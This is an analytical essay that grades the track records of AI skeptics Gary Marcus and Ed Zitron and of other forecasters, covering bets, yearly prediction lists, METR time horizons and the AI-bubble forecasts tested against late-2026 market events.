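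Marcus and Brundage could also dispute what counts as "little or no human involvement." In *Nobel Prizes and The AI Hype Hall of Fame*, Marcus expected AI to help future laureates but doubted that it would soon conceive of and carry out such work on its own. He could cite Alpöge's guidance on the Riemann hypothesis to support an objection, while Brundage could cite OpenAI's October results, most of which began with one prompt.

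"Pulitzer-caliber" is vaguer still. It could mean that a book would win, that it would be a finalist, or that critics who didn't know the author would rank it with past winners. The first reading would exclude almost every good book. Even the people who award the prize disagree. In 2012 the Pulitzer board gave no fiction prize, although its jury had nominated three novels. A blind comparison with recent finalists would be fairer, but Marcus and Brundage didn't specify one.

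There is some weak evidence that AI has not reached that level. *Hurtling through 2026*, an August review of one person's forecasts, includes a prediction that AI could make an original story game from a one-paragraph prompt, with ten hours of play as good as the text adventure *Counterfeit Monkey*. The author consulted two AI models, Sol and Fable, and both concluded that this had clearly not happened yet. The evidence is weak because the prediction was about a game rather than a novel, and the standard was one player's taste.

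### Marcus's own count

Marcus wrote in December 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the ten tasks, "or maybe any", as he had predicted a year earlier. On September 2, 2026, he put the number of tasks solved at "approximately zero". Brundage is not known to have published his own count.

Marcus's September figure predates the Riemann proof and OpenAI's October papers, so it is of little use for judging the ninth and tenth tasks now. For the other tasks, the figure depends on how strictly he reads the terms. In the same post he complained that machines still make things up. If one invented fact in a thousand obituaries is enough to fail, AI has failed the third task, but newspapers would fail it too, since they regularly correct errors in their obituaries. Apart from the 20 papers in the proof task, the terms don't specify how many attempts an AI gets or how many it may fail.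 Marcus also shouldn't be the one to decide, because he is a party to the bet.

### Other bets

Other people who doubted fast progress have already conceded. In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu disputed a claim that there was a better than 30% chance of extremely dangerous AI within three to seven years. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they called the claim strongly overstated, and they made a bet with two people. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* lists the milestones, which included a score above 90% on a set of difficult math problems and a robot that could wash dishes without breaking any. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December, although the bet was to run until 2026. One of them later admitted to careless drafting, including a mistake about inflation.

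Litt also bet that AI would not be able to write a mathematics paper worthy of a prestigious journal. He conceded that bet too, according to Be Giant's *Why this prof bet against AI’s math skills* (August 2026).

These concessions make doubters look worse than a full record might. Someone who bets that AI won't do something by a certain date can lose at any time before then but can win only once the date passes, so doubters lose every bet that ends early. A fair count would have to wait until all the deadlines had passed.

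A bet on a crash works the other way, because the skeptic needs something to happen. *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash* is an agreement between two people called Remmelt and Marcus (not Gary Marcus). Remmelt gets $25,000 if at least two of these happen:

- OpenAI's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $1.6 billion.
- Anthropic's revenue for 2025 or 2026 is below $400 million.
- Nvidia's data center revenue falls below $8.5 billion in any quarter up to the end of 2026.

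Remmelt gave himself about a 25% chance of winning, and his opponent gave him about 4%. By those estimates, Remmelt should be willing to risk up to about $8,300 to win $25,000 (0.25 ÷ 0.75 × 25,000), and his opponent should accept any stake from Remmelt above about $1,040 (0.04 ÷ 0.96 × 25,000). Any stake between those two amounts would look good to both sides.

Remmelt has effectively lost, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenues are many times higher than these limits. The result is clear because the criteria are numbers that the companies report or that leak. But the bet covered only revenue, so AI shares could lose most of their value and both companies could run out of money without Remmelt winning.

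## How Gary Marcus's predictions have fared

Most of Marcus's forecasts are in yearly lists rather than bets, so nobody agreed beforehand on how to judge them. He grades the lists himself, and gave himself seven out of seven for 2024 and 16 out of 17 for the 2025 predictions he was most confident about.

How impressive those marks are depends on the predictions. A stranger should be able to tell from the wording whether a prediction came true. The forecaster should also state a confidence level, because being wrong after saying 99% is a much bigger mistake than after saying 55%. A clear, correct prediction still deserves little credit if everyone else expected the same thing.

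A skeptic who correctly doubts an event that others also thought unlikely gains little in Brier score, the squared gap between a forecast and the outcome. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who worries about AI risk and writes the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, gave a 5% chance that by the end of the year an AI would outdo the world's leading expert in any field. If it doesn't happen, Cotra's penalty is 0.05² = 0.0025. A skeptic who had said 1% would have a penalty of 0.01² = 0.0001, which is only 0.0024 lower.

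Forecasters could earn more credit on a question most people got wrong, which was whether OpenAI would release GPT-5 in 2024. In January of that year, a prediction market gave it a 76% chance. OpenAI didn't release it, so the market's penalty was 0.76² = 0.5776, while someone who had said 30% would have had a penalty of 0.09. That difference is equal to the credit from about 200 correct predictions of "no AGI this year".

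Marcus rates his predictions for 2025 as high, medium or low confidence but gives no percentages, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for them.

### The seven predictions for 2024

In March 2024, Marcus summarized his seven predictions for the year in a tweet. At the end of the year he wrote that all seven were "pretty much right on the money", with a possible caveat for OpenAI's o3, which the company had announced in December but not released. He later asked Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, for a critique. Habryka wrote down the opposite of each prediction and asked which version better described what had happened. The table shows Habryka's marks, where 1 means fully right.

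| Prediction | Habryka's mark | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 10 models at GPT-4's level | 0.35 | More than 20, judging by the computing power used to train them |
| No massive advance (no GPT-5, or a disappointing one) | 0 | No GPT-5, but the first reasoning models |
| Price wars | 1 | Companies undercut each other |
| Very little moat for anyone | 0.8 | Many similar models, but the same companies stayed in front |
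| No robust solution to hallucinations | 1 | Nobody found one |
| Modest lasting corporate adoption | 0 | Companies rushed to try AI, but it accounted for at most 3.5% of working hours |
| Modest profits, split 7 to 10 ways | 0.1 | Most model makers lost money, while Nvidia made a great deal |

Habryka's marks add up to 3.25. He thought someone could argue for four, and that five would be a serious stretch.

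Habryka's method is good at exposing vague predictions, because if people can defend both a prediction and its opposite, the prediction didn't rule out much. But the result depends on how the critic words the opposite. Marcus predicted "modest" adoption, and Habryka's opposite was that adoption would be either close to zero or among the fastest in US history. He judged that it was among the fastest. If his opposite had been that most companies would come to rely on AI, he would probably have sided with Marcus. On profits, Habryka counted Nvidia, while Marcus exempted chipmakers, though he did so only in his review at the end of the year.

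Marcus called the critique uncharitable and objected most to the zero for GPT-5. He said practically everyone had thought GPT-5 was imminent and he had taken a risk by predicting otherwise. The market's 76% estimate supports his account. He named a product, disagreed with most forecasters and was right, which makes this one of the best calls in any of his lists. But he also predicted "no massive advance", and reasoning models were a massive advance. Half a point seems fair, and with a little more credit for adoption and profits, his total comes to between four and five.

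He also admitted some mistakes from outside the list. He was "flat out wrong about investors", since he had doubted that OpenAI would get another big funding round and it got one at a valuation of over $150 billion. AI-generated misinformation had also done less damage than he feared. But in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release, he had specifically warned that chatbots would soon be linked to deaths, and by his account the first case came in 2023.

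### The 25 predictions for 2025

Marcus published the next list on the last day or so of 2024. The grades below are for the end of 2025.

| Prediction | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **High confidence** | | |
| No AGI | Right | Musk was one of the few who expected it so soon |
| No system solves more than four of the ten tasks in the Brundage bet | Right | None was clearly solved even a year later |
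| Little or no profit from models | Right | OpenAI and Anthropic lost money |
| Very little US regulation to protect consumers | Mostly right | California passed SB 53, but Congress passed no broad law |
| AI safety institutes can't stop dangerous models | Right | They had no such power |
| Unreliability, hallucinations and reasoning errors persist (three items) | Right | These are close to being one prediction |
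| Agents are overhyped and unreliable, except in narrow uses | Right | Programming was the main exception |
| No humanoid robot close to Rosie from *The Jetsons* | Right | Robots still did little useful work in homes |
| OpenAI previews products months or years early | Too vague | "Months" covers almost any delay |
| Few if any radiologists replaced | Right | Their employment grew |
| Driverless cars stay in a modest number of cities | Right | Waymo served five major US cities |
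| Copyright lawsuits continue | Right | Large lawsuits usually take years |
| Power use rises and few companies disclose theirs | Right | Companies kept building data centers |
| AI replaces less than 10% of the work force | Right | Nothing close to this happened |
| Three earlier predictions about o3 (one item) | No single grade | One could fail while the others held |
| **Medium confidence** | | |
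| No technical moat, and some European systems catch up | Half right | Leading models were similar, but none was European |
| Few companies or consumers adopt o3 widely | Mostly right | Before GPT-5, only 7% of ChatGPT Plus subscribers and under 1% of free users used a reasoning model on a given day |
| Companies' use of AI stays tentative | Half right | Many only experimented, but spending rose very fast |
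| Valuations of AI companies may start to fall | Wrong | They rose |
| Sora has trouble with physics | Too vague | A single bad video would be enough |
| Neurosymbolic AI becomes much more prominent | Depends on the definition | True if an LLM that runs code counts |
| **Low confidence** | | |
| Generative AI plays an important part in a large cyberattack | Arguably right | Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude against about 30 organizations |
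| No huge, across-the-board leap that deserves the name GPT-5 | Mostly right | The real GPT-5 disappointed many people |

Marcus's count of 16 out of 17 is therefore about right, although he didn't say which prediction he got wrong. If "high confidence" meant 90%, he should have got about 15 of the 17 right, so he wasn't overconfident.

Most of the 17 predictions were easy to get right. Someone who knew little about AI and predicted that 2025 would be much like 2024 would have done nearly as well. A reader pointed out under the post that even 5 to 10% unemployment from AI would be massive in a single year, so a ceiling of 10% ruled out very little. His riskier predictions are mostly in the other two groups, where his record is mixed.

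He also seems to have underestimated demand, as did people who expected more from AI. Cotra had predicted that the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion.

### The list for 2026

The first prediction on Marcus's list for 2026 is that AGI won't arrive in 2026 or 2027. In December 2025 he doubted that many people would still publicly disagree. He is very likely right about 2026, since agents still make mistakes at routine jobs that most people can do.

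The part about 2027 has become much more contested. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., November 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher, meaning one that a company would rather have than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. METR had just estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused around 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, though earlier in the year the forecasters had put the speedup far behind it. This is still a forecast by people who have long expected fast progress, but Marcus can no longer present his own as widely accepted.

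Marcus's prediction that household robots would be "all demo and very little product" has fared better. In mid-2026, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could find its way around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory. One of Brooks's companies has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, so he knows the problem well.

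Marcus also predicted that people would remember 2025 as the year of the "peak bubble". That looks wrong so far, because Anthropic held a very successful public offering in November 2026. Marcus declared that same month that the bubble had burst, but even if he was right, it didn't obviously peak in 2025. He had allowed that valuations might rise before they fell, which makes the prediction hard to refute. The prediction wasn't unusual either. Transformer's writers disagree with Ed Zitron about most things, but its *Nine AI predictions for 2026* also called a crash "highly likely".

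The other predictions are harder to grade. Marcus predicted that work on alternatives to LLMs would "escalate", which almost any new project could confirm. He also predicted a growing backlash against AI, and Sanders and Casar's bill to ban superintelligence suggests that it did grow. He wrote that Trump might "eventually" distance himself from AI, but set no deadline. He also expected this list to be less accurate than the last one, which would be correct if the other predictions failed.

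### 2,218 claims graded by AI

The yearly lists are a small part of Marcus's writing. In March 2026 Dave Goldblatt had Claude and ChatGPT go through 474 posts, dating back to May 2022, and grade every testable claim they could find. *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong* (davegoldblatt, 2026) counts 2,218 claims. Marcus's specific technical criticisms held up best, and his predictions of a crash held up worst.

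Goldblatt said in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, that the evidence supported 57% of 120 claims about hallucinations and contradicted 41% of 63 claims about a bubble. Because claims can also be unsettled, these figures don't show how many of the hallucination claims were wrong or how many of the bubble claims were right. Goldblatt thought the overall accuracy was a distraction. He was more struck that Marcus said more and more often that deep learning was hitting a wall as the evidence against that claim grew.

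These numbers are only a rough guide, because no person checked the grades. The main results come from Claude's judgment, without a record of its reasons or sources. One commenter asked why Claude had marked as "supported" a claim that Tesla's product names might have caused deaths. Goldblatt could point to crash investigations, but conceded that the dataset contained none of that evidence. He also had no good answer to the objection that an LLM was grading claims about LLMs.

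The dataset also gives easy and hard claims the same weight. Another commenter found that the "supported" claims included one that a cat holding a remote control shouldn't have a human hand. A writer who makes 90 claims that everyone accepts and 10 bold ones that all turn out wrong still scores 90%. A third commenter suggested grading chains of claims, so that a true statement would earn less when Marcus used it to support a false conclusion. That would better test his main argument, since most people agree that LLMs hallucinate but disagree about what follows from it.

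### Old test questions and the forecast of a slowdown

Marcus's claim about a wall matters most. One way to check it is to see whether later models could answer the questions he used to show LLMs' limits. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, reviewed the history of those questions in February 2025. He found that GPT-3 and then GPT-4 had each solved most of the questions that the previous model had got wrong, as Scott Alexander had expected.

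Marcus then published a new set of ChatGPT failures. He had asked it for a table of US states with their population, area and income, and it left out some states. Todd noticed that Marcus was using the free version, which ran GPT-4o, a model from the previous May. Todd used o1, a reasoning model available with a $20 subscription, and it listed all 50 states. It also correctly counted the vowels in their names. GPT-4o had failed a similar task with Canadian provinces.

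Todd's test was small, and retrying only the questions that an older model failed can exaggerate the improvement. He agreed with Marcus that agents weren't working well yet, but showed that Marcus was drawing conclusions about the whole technology from a model that was already out of date. Someone who does this repeatedly will find real mistakes but misjudge how long they will last.

METR's time horizons are a more systematic test. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that METR times skilled people on a range of tasks and has AI models attempt the same ones. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes 50% of the time. For example, a model that completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and few day-long tasks has a time horizon of two hours.

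The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that it had reached 27 hours by November 2026, on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. At that rate the horizon grows about tenfold in a year, compared with 3.3-fold (2^(12/7)) under METR's original estimate of a doubling every seven months.

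In December 2024 Marcus predicted that LLM progress would keep slowing. On this measure it has sped up, so that forecast was wrong. His narrower claim, that making models bigger would bring diminishing returns, could still be true. Companies spend far more on computing each year, so models can improve quickly even if each extra dollar achieves less. Companies also now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, attributes much of the recent speed to this change and predicts slower progress by 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a large share of computing budgets.

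The time horizons have limits that matter here:

- The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a two-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do every intellectual task that takes a person two hours.
- The exact lengths are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that a plausible error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
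- AI does worse when success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff asked models to design new tests for AI and found none of the designs useful.
- Real work may be harder than test tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimates based on METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the estimates were 33 and 41 times as long as the companies' own figures.

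These limits support Marcus's claims about reliability, since a 50% success rate is far too low for most jobs. But they don't support his forecast of a slowdown, because errors in the estimates of how long tasks take people would have to grow steadily over the years to create a false trend.

### Two forecasters with clearer records

Brooks is about as skeptical as Marcus but keeps better records. On January 1, 2018, he published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and spaceflight, and promised to review them every year until 2050. He has never changed the original wording. In most of them he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, and in some he adds a year by which it will have happened. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026), his eighth review, concludes that the predictions have held up well but were "a little too optimistic".

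Brooks's format also has a weakness, because a prediction that something will happen no earlier than 2028 counts as correct even if it happens in 2090. He expects to mark his prediction about people on Mars as "not wrong" in 2032, although he now considers it wildly optimistic. He can also score himself generously. He predicted that the next big thing "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts LLMs as fulfilling that prediction even though they are deep learning.

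In 2018 he considered predicting when Bitcoin, then worth about $13,000, would fall to $200, but he wisely dropped the idea because he had no expertise in such prices. Marcus has kept making forecasts about markets, which are also outside his field, and these have been his weakest.

Cotra gives probabilities, so others can score her predictions. For 2026 she listed five tasks she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five she gave about a 20% chance. By mid-August, according to Planned Obsolescence (2026), AI had beaten a Pokémon game and solved every problem at the International Mathematical Olympiad, both on the 80% list. It had also arguably produced research good enough for a top mathematics journal, which was on the 20% list. She thought AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50% faster than she had predicted. But nobody had seen an agent plan a wedding,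 and she wasn't sure one could organize a child's birthday party.

She overcorrected her forecast about time horizons. In January she expected the longest horizon at the end of 2026 to be 24 hours. A month later Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, and she wrote in Planned Obsolescence that her forecast was much too low and that the real figure would be over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours is much closer to her first forecast, although the tasks had changed by then. Readers can check both the forecast and the overcorrection because she wrote down numbers.

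The fairest comparison would be to ask skeptics and people who worry about AI risk the same questions. One survey did this for 2025 with 413 forecasters. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that three of the project's staff came 10th, 16th and 41st, although all three expected faster progress than occurred on some programming and research tests. Marcus recommended the survey's questions to his readers but doesn't seem to have answered them himself.

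## How Ed Zitron's predictions and the forecasts of a crash have fared

Zitron's predictions are scattered through long essays, talks and interviews, unlike Marcus's numbered lists, so anyone grading them must first decide what counts as a prediction. Luu, a software engineer who used to work at Google, tried to grade them in 2026, in the same audit that quotes Timothy B. Lee's correction of Zitron's revenue spreadsheet.

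### How Luu chose what to grade

Luu had seen a list of Zitron's failed predictions on r/accelerate, a Reddit forum for enthusiasts of fast AI progress, but could not tell whether its author had chosen them fairly. To avoid bias, Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying right or wrong ones, then read or skimmed the posts it linked to. Luu came to think that the Reddit list had not singled out especially bad predictions, though it included some of the more absurd-sounding ones. Luu dropped a prediction if ChatGPT had misread the post, if it could not be proved wrong, if it was almost certain to come true, or if its deadline had not yet passed. ChatGPT's misreadings had mostly made Zitron look worse.

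The Reddit list included a prediction that OpenAI would collapse within 12 to 24 months. Zitron had actually written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money. Luu gave him no credit for this because OpenAI's own projections showed that its costs would exceed its revenue, which left almost no other possibilities.

Leaving out safe predictions makes a forecaster look worse. Someone who makes 20 safe predictions that come true and 10 bold ones that don't is right 67% of the time on the full list and 0% on the bold ones. Luu's choice to leave out safe predictions makes sense because people quote Zitron for his bold claims, but the audit therefore can't show how often he is right overall.

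Luu also disclosed possible biases. Luu owns index funds and a few startup investments, doesn't work for an AI company, and once failed a phone interview at one. Luu has argued since 2015 that people underestimate how many jobs AI can take, but found in 2022 that well-known futurists had mostly been wrong about fast progress. Several of Zitron's readers wrote to say, falsely, that Luu works at Nvidia.

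The audit's tone is contemptuous, and Luu admits that reading so many bad arguments makes it hard to stay careful. ChatGPT and Claude checked a draft and found minor errors. After publication, a reader pointed out that a prediction Luu had taken to be about GPT-5 was probably about GPT-4.5.

### What the audit found

Luu concluded that Zitron had been wrong about nearly everything that could be checked, often after expressing total certainty. For example, Google forecast 500 million users for its chatbot Gemini by the end of the year, and Gemini reached 750 million. Zitron had called the forecast "so unrealistic that someone at Google should have been fired", and named its chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

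Zitron had also said that Google was so desperate for growth that it was forcing AI into all its products. One of Luu's readers pointed out that a company doing this can raise its user count as high as it likes, so Zitron had no reason to find 500 million absurd. For the same reason, the 750 million users show that his forecast was wrong, but not that they all wanted Gemini.

*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reprints another of Luu's cases. Zitron wrote that the coding startup Cursor was dying and would have to sell itself cheaply, and that even $10 billion was not a plausible price. SpaceX bought it in 2026 for $60 billion, six times that amount. His prediction about the price was wrong, although a high price during a boom doesn't prove that Cursor is a good business, and Zitron's sources had told him it spent more on models than it earned.

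Luu examined one case in detail. In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said the big technology companies were turning to AI because they no longer knew how to grow. He also named Google and Microsoft. The table gives Luu's figures in billions of dollars, using those of Google's parent company, Alphabet, for Google. The growth rates compare the first half of 2026 with the first half of 2025.

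| | Revenue, 2024 | Revenue, 2025 | Growth, early 2026 | Operating profit, 2024 | Operating profit, 2025 | Growth, early 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 165 | 201 | 30% | 69 | 83 | 10% |
| Alphabet | 350 | 403 | 23% | 112 | 129 | 30% |
| Microsoft | 262 | 305 | 18% | 118 | 143 | 19% |

None of these companies was dying. Zitron could point to Meta, whose profit growth fell from 48% in 2024 to 10% in early 2026 even as its revenue growth sped up, because its costs are rising faster than its sales. Microsoft's growth also depends partly on OpenAI, which could not keep paying if its investors stopped funding it. These are reasons to worry about the next few years, but in 2024 Zitron was describing companies that had already run out of ideas.

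His evidence was weak too. For Meta, he relied on an estimate by Similarweb, an outside firm, that Facebook's monthly users had fallen, although most other estimates were rising. For Google, he blamed one executive, Prabhakar Raghavan, for ruining the search engine. But Luu, who worked at Google in 2013, recalls a colleague explaining even then how the company would make ads look more like search results, in steps too small for internal critics to stop. Each step brought in more money, so while the changes may be bad for users, they don't show that Google can't grow.

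Zitron also argued in 2024 that hallucinations had improved as much as they ever would, which would have kept AI near its 2024 level. Luu had already noticed that programmers could get around this by letting a model keep trying until its code ran and passed its tests. Coding agents now do this routinely. In January 2026 Zitron said that models were "basically the same as they were a year ago". By METR's measure, AI's time horizon grew about twelvefold between March 2025 and February 2026. Luu distrusts that measure and points instead to better code and video. Either way, Zitron was wrong about something he could have checked, although Luu notes that in mid-2026 Zitron admitted some improvement.

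Luu treats Zitron's most scornful forecasts as if Zitron had given them a probability of at least 99.9999%. This is debatable, because an insult doesn't translate into a precise probability, but assuming 90% instead would hardly change Zitron's Brier score. A wrong forecast scores 0.81 at 90% and almost exactly 1 at 99.9999%.

### What Zitron and his readers answer

*How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?* (Heer, 2026) reports that Zitron told *Vanity Fair* he had learned a lot since 2024. This is a reasonable answer about his 2024 predictions, but it doesn't cover what he said about models in January 2026.

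Luu read many online discussions to see how Zitron's readers defend him. Some reply that a critic hasn't dealt with his other points. Others deny that he made claims he did make, or point out that people who promote AI have been wrong too, which is true but doesn't make his forecasts more accurate. Some say that he is early rather than wrong, but that defense doesn't work for his claim that models had stopped improving, because later events can't make it true.

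A better defense comes from a Hacker News commenter called yousif_123123, whom Tsai quotes. The commenter thinks Zitron is right about three things:

- OpenAI and Anthropic probably won't earn enough to meet their spending commitments, because programmers will move much of their work to cheaper open models.
- Managers who don't understand AI are pushing their staff to use it.
- If companies build more data centers than customers need, the losses could spread, because insurers and private lenders have put money into them.

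These claims are more modest and more plausible than Zitron's. The commenter isn't sure that OpenAI or Anthropic will fail and expects larger companies to absorb them. Tsai also reprints a passage in which Nick Heer, the blogger who reported the *Vanity Fair* answer, notes that financial experts and more careful journalists have raised similar concerns. A reader can therefore take the danger seriously without relying on Zitron's forecasts.

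The Argument's *AI's biggest critic has lost the plot* makes a different criticism, that Zitron's conclusion has stayed the same while his arguments have changed. It links to six occasions in two years on which he suggested that the bubble was about to burst. In 2024 and 2025 he mostly argued that businesses weren't really using AI or getting value from it. In 2026 he has relied more on allegations, such as that Anthropic had misled people about its revenue. It isn't wrong to find new reasons for an old belief, but he should have become less confident for a while when Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in a year, because that took away much of his original reason for expecting a crash.

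### The dates they gave

Both Marcus and Zitron have said when they expected the AI bubble to burst, though some of their forecasts have no deadline.

| Forecast | Forecaster | Deadline | Result by December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI companies will have to raise prices, and so will the businesses that build on their models | Zitron, September 2024 | None | Mixed: some customers' bills have soared, but competition has pushed prices down |
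| The bubble will pop "No later than Q2 2026" | Zitron | June 30, 2026 | Wrong |
| The bubble peaked in September 2025 and will probably fall apart in 2026 | Marcus | End of 2026 | Wrong for Anthropic, partly right for Nvidia |
| The bubble will burst in 2026 | Zitron, December 2025 | End of 2026 | Not yet, by his own account |
| "I still expect the whole thing to collapse, sooner or later" | Marcus, August 2026 | None | Nothing could refute it |

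Zitron made the first forecast in an essay on what he called the subprime AI crisis. He returned to it in *Anthropic and OpenAI Have Begun The Subprime AI Crisis*, where he explained that companies selling at a massive loss must eventually raise their prices, which forces their customers to raise theirs. He didn't allow enough for rivals that would accept losses to keep their customers.

Zitron made his second forecast when someone asked him to guess a date, and he said the bubble would pop by the end of the second quarter of 2026. He had been reluctant to guess, writing in *AI Bubble 2027* that he was hesitant to give "any direct timelines" while markets were irrational. Despite that reluctance, he also published an essay for paying subscribers called *How The AI Bubble Bursts In 2026* on December 22, 2025. His second-quarter guess turned out badly, as Anthropic made an operating profit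 of nearly a billion dollars that quarter.

Zitron at one point decided that giving dates wasn't very useful and that it was better to describe what a burst would involve, according to a passage Luu quotes. On his podcast he said that if OpenAI dies, "the bubble bursts aggressively and brutally", according to a transcript excerpt from StationLM's *Better Offline*. His July 2026 essay *Let AI Burn* calls the AI bubble essentially an OpenAI bubble, according to a Chinese summary by the financial site cnyes. He compares OpenAI to Lehman Brothers, the bank whose failure in 2008 exposed how much other institutions had borrowed.

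This forecast is easier to check than "the bubble will burst", because people will know if OpenAI goes bankrupt. It is less clear whether Zitron would be right if Microsoft bought OpenAI to save it, or if AI shares lost most of their value while OpenAI survived. Luu also noticed that Zitron's forecasts now have fewer deadlines, which makes them harder to prove wrong. Still, Zitron has picked the weaker of the two big companies, since OpenAI has much larger operating losses and its sales have stalled.

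In *the ai bubble is all over now baby*, Marcus argued that LLMs can't be reliable because they have no internal model of the world, and that without reliability "profits are limited". He said the problem was old but people had finally recognized it as inherent in the design, and that "the whole thing will begin to unwind" once they understood the implications. By August 2026 he was less specific, writing in *Two ways it might all fall apart* that the collapse could come suddenly or "as a slow fizzle".

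### November 2026

In October Marcus pointed out that shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, had fallen by more than half in six months. On November 5 stock markets lost $2.5 trillion in a day, according to his headline, and he told readers that the generative AI bubble "may finally have popped".

The fall was large, but it wasn't enough to show that he was right. US shares lost more than $6 trillion in two days in April 2025 after President Trump announced new tariffs, but the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, reached a new record before the end of June.

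A week later Jensen Huang resigned, effective immediately, as chief executive of Nvidia, which he had co-founded and run for 33 years (Barrett, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*). According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigns* (Franzen, 2026), the *New York Times* had reported that he had affairs with a subordinate and with a businesswoman who worked at an Nvidia customer and whom US intelligence suspected of spying for China.

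Nvidia's shares fell more than 14% when trading opened on November 12. The Bull's *Nvidia Stock Down 12% as Jensen Huang Resigns Today* (2026) gives a price of $152.84, which implies a close of about $174 the day before. Some investors evidently saw a chance to buy cheaply, and later that morning the loss had shrunk to 7%, according to Tangermann's *It’s a Really, Really Bad Day for Nvidia* (2026). The shares were then down a little over 14% for the year, so roughly half of the year's decline had happened before Huang left. Colette Kress, the company's chief financial officer, replaced him on an interim basis.

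Tangermann adds that Nvidia had last traded this low in early July 2025. This partly supports Marcus, because anyone who sold Nvidia shares at his "peak" in September 2025 got a better price than they would have that morning.

On November 16 Marcus published a post called "Game over, man?". Three days later Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising about $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. The Associated Press reported that the price rose 17% on the first day, to about $97, which valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion. The price fell below $83 within a week, according to *Fortune*, but by December 4 it was around $120, about 45% above the offer price.

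At that price Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion, or 32 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, so investors must expect it to grow much more. The 45% rise in less than two weeks also suggests that they have little idea what it is worth. Anthropic sold only about 5% of its shares, so a fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price of every share.

A sale this large would be unlikely if the bubble had burst on November 5, but a crash could still come. After the internet bubble peaked in March 2000, the Nasdaq index fell 37% by late May and then rose 35% by mid-July. By October 2002, it was 78% below its peak.

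Two weeks after Marcus thought the bubble might have popped, Zitron, the other leading forecaster of a crash, didn't think it had. In *Premium: Bursting Bubbles*, published the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he wrote that "the bubble is yet to burst" but that the burst was clearly coming. His free essay of December 1, *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*, still promotes his paid newsletter as a guide to the finances of the AI bubble.

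In the same November post, Zitron accepted that LLMs are now dangerous tools for ordinary cybercriminals. He denied that this weakens his broader claim that the abilities and financial returns of LLMs are overstated. It does weaken the claim about abilities, since a model that can help someone break into a company must be good at something difficult.

### Whether the fall came for the reasons they gave

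Marcus expected investors to lose faith once they understood that LLMs can't be reliable, and Zitron expected OpenAI to run out of money. Neither predicted that Nvidia's shares would fall because of its chief executive's private life. Marcus wrote on November 9 that none of the Huang affair had been on his "bingo card".

The fall on November 5 is harder to explain because it followed two events. The first *New York Times* report on the scandal came out on October 29, and Anthropic's filing on November 2 revealed its slower growth and third-quarter losses. The fall fits Zitron's reasons fairly well if the filing worried investors, but it fits neither writer's reasons if the scandal did. CoreWeave's decline began months before either event, so it is better evidence of doubts about AI itself.

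Zitron or Marcus could answer that the trigger hardly matters, because a scandal can cause a crash only if shares are already too expensive. Franzen raised a similar possibility when he asked how much of America's AI expansion depended on investors' faith in Huang as a dealmaker. This reasoning is sensible, but it also implies that prices should keep falling after the shock. Instead, Nvidia recovered half of its loss within hours, and a week later investors bought $81 billion of Anthropic's shares.

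The leading companies' revenue doesn't fit Marcus's explanation either. If customers were giving up on LLMs because they are unreliable, that revenue should be shrinking, but Anthropic's is still growing quickly. OpenAI's has stalled, most likely because customers prefer a competitor that sells the same kind of model.

### A forecast that comes true years late

Marcus first warned of a possible AI bubble in August 2023. Zitron complains that people who warn of a bubble early are told that being early is the same as being wrong. He has a point, because nobody can reliably predict the month of a crash, and a warning can be right about the danger even if prices rise for another two years.

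Someone who keeps predicting a crash will probably be right eventually, even without any insight. Suppose AI shares have a 20% chance of crashing in any given year. A person who predicts a crash every year from 2023 to 2026 then has a 59% chance of being right at least once (1 − 0.8⁴). One correct prediction in four is about what luck alone would produce, so it is weak evidence that the person's reasons were good.

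An early warning can also be expensive to follow. If a share triples after the warning, it has to fall by more than two thirds before someone who sold at once comes out ahead. Nvidia traded at just under $50 at the end of August 2023, adjusted for a later share split, so even at $152.84 it was worth three times as much as when Marcus gave his first warning.

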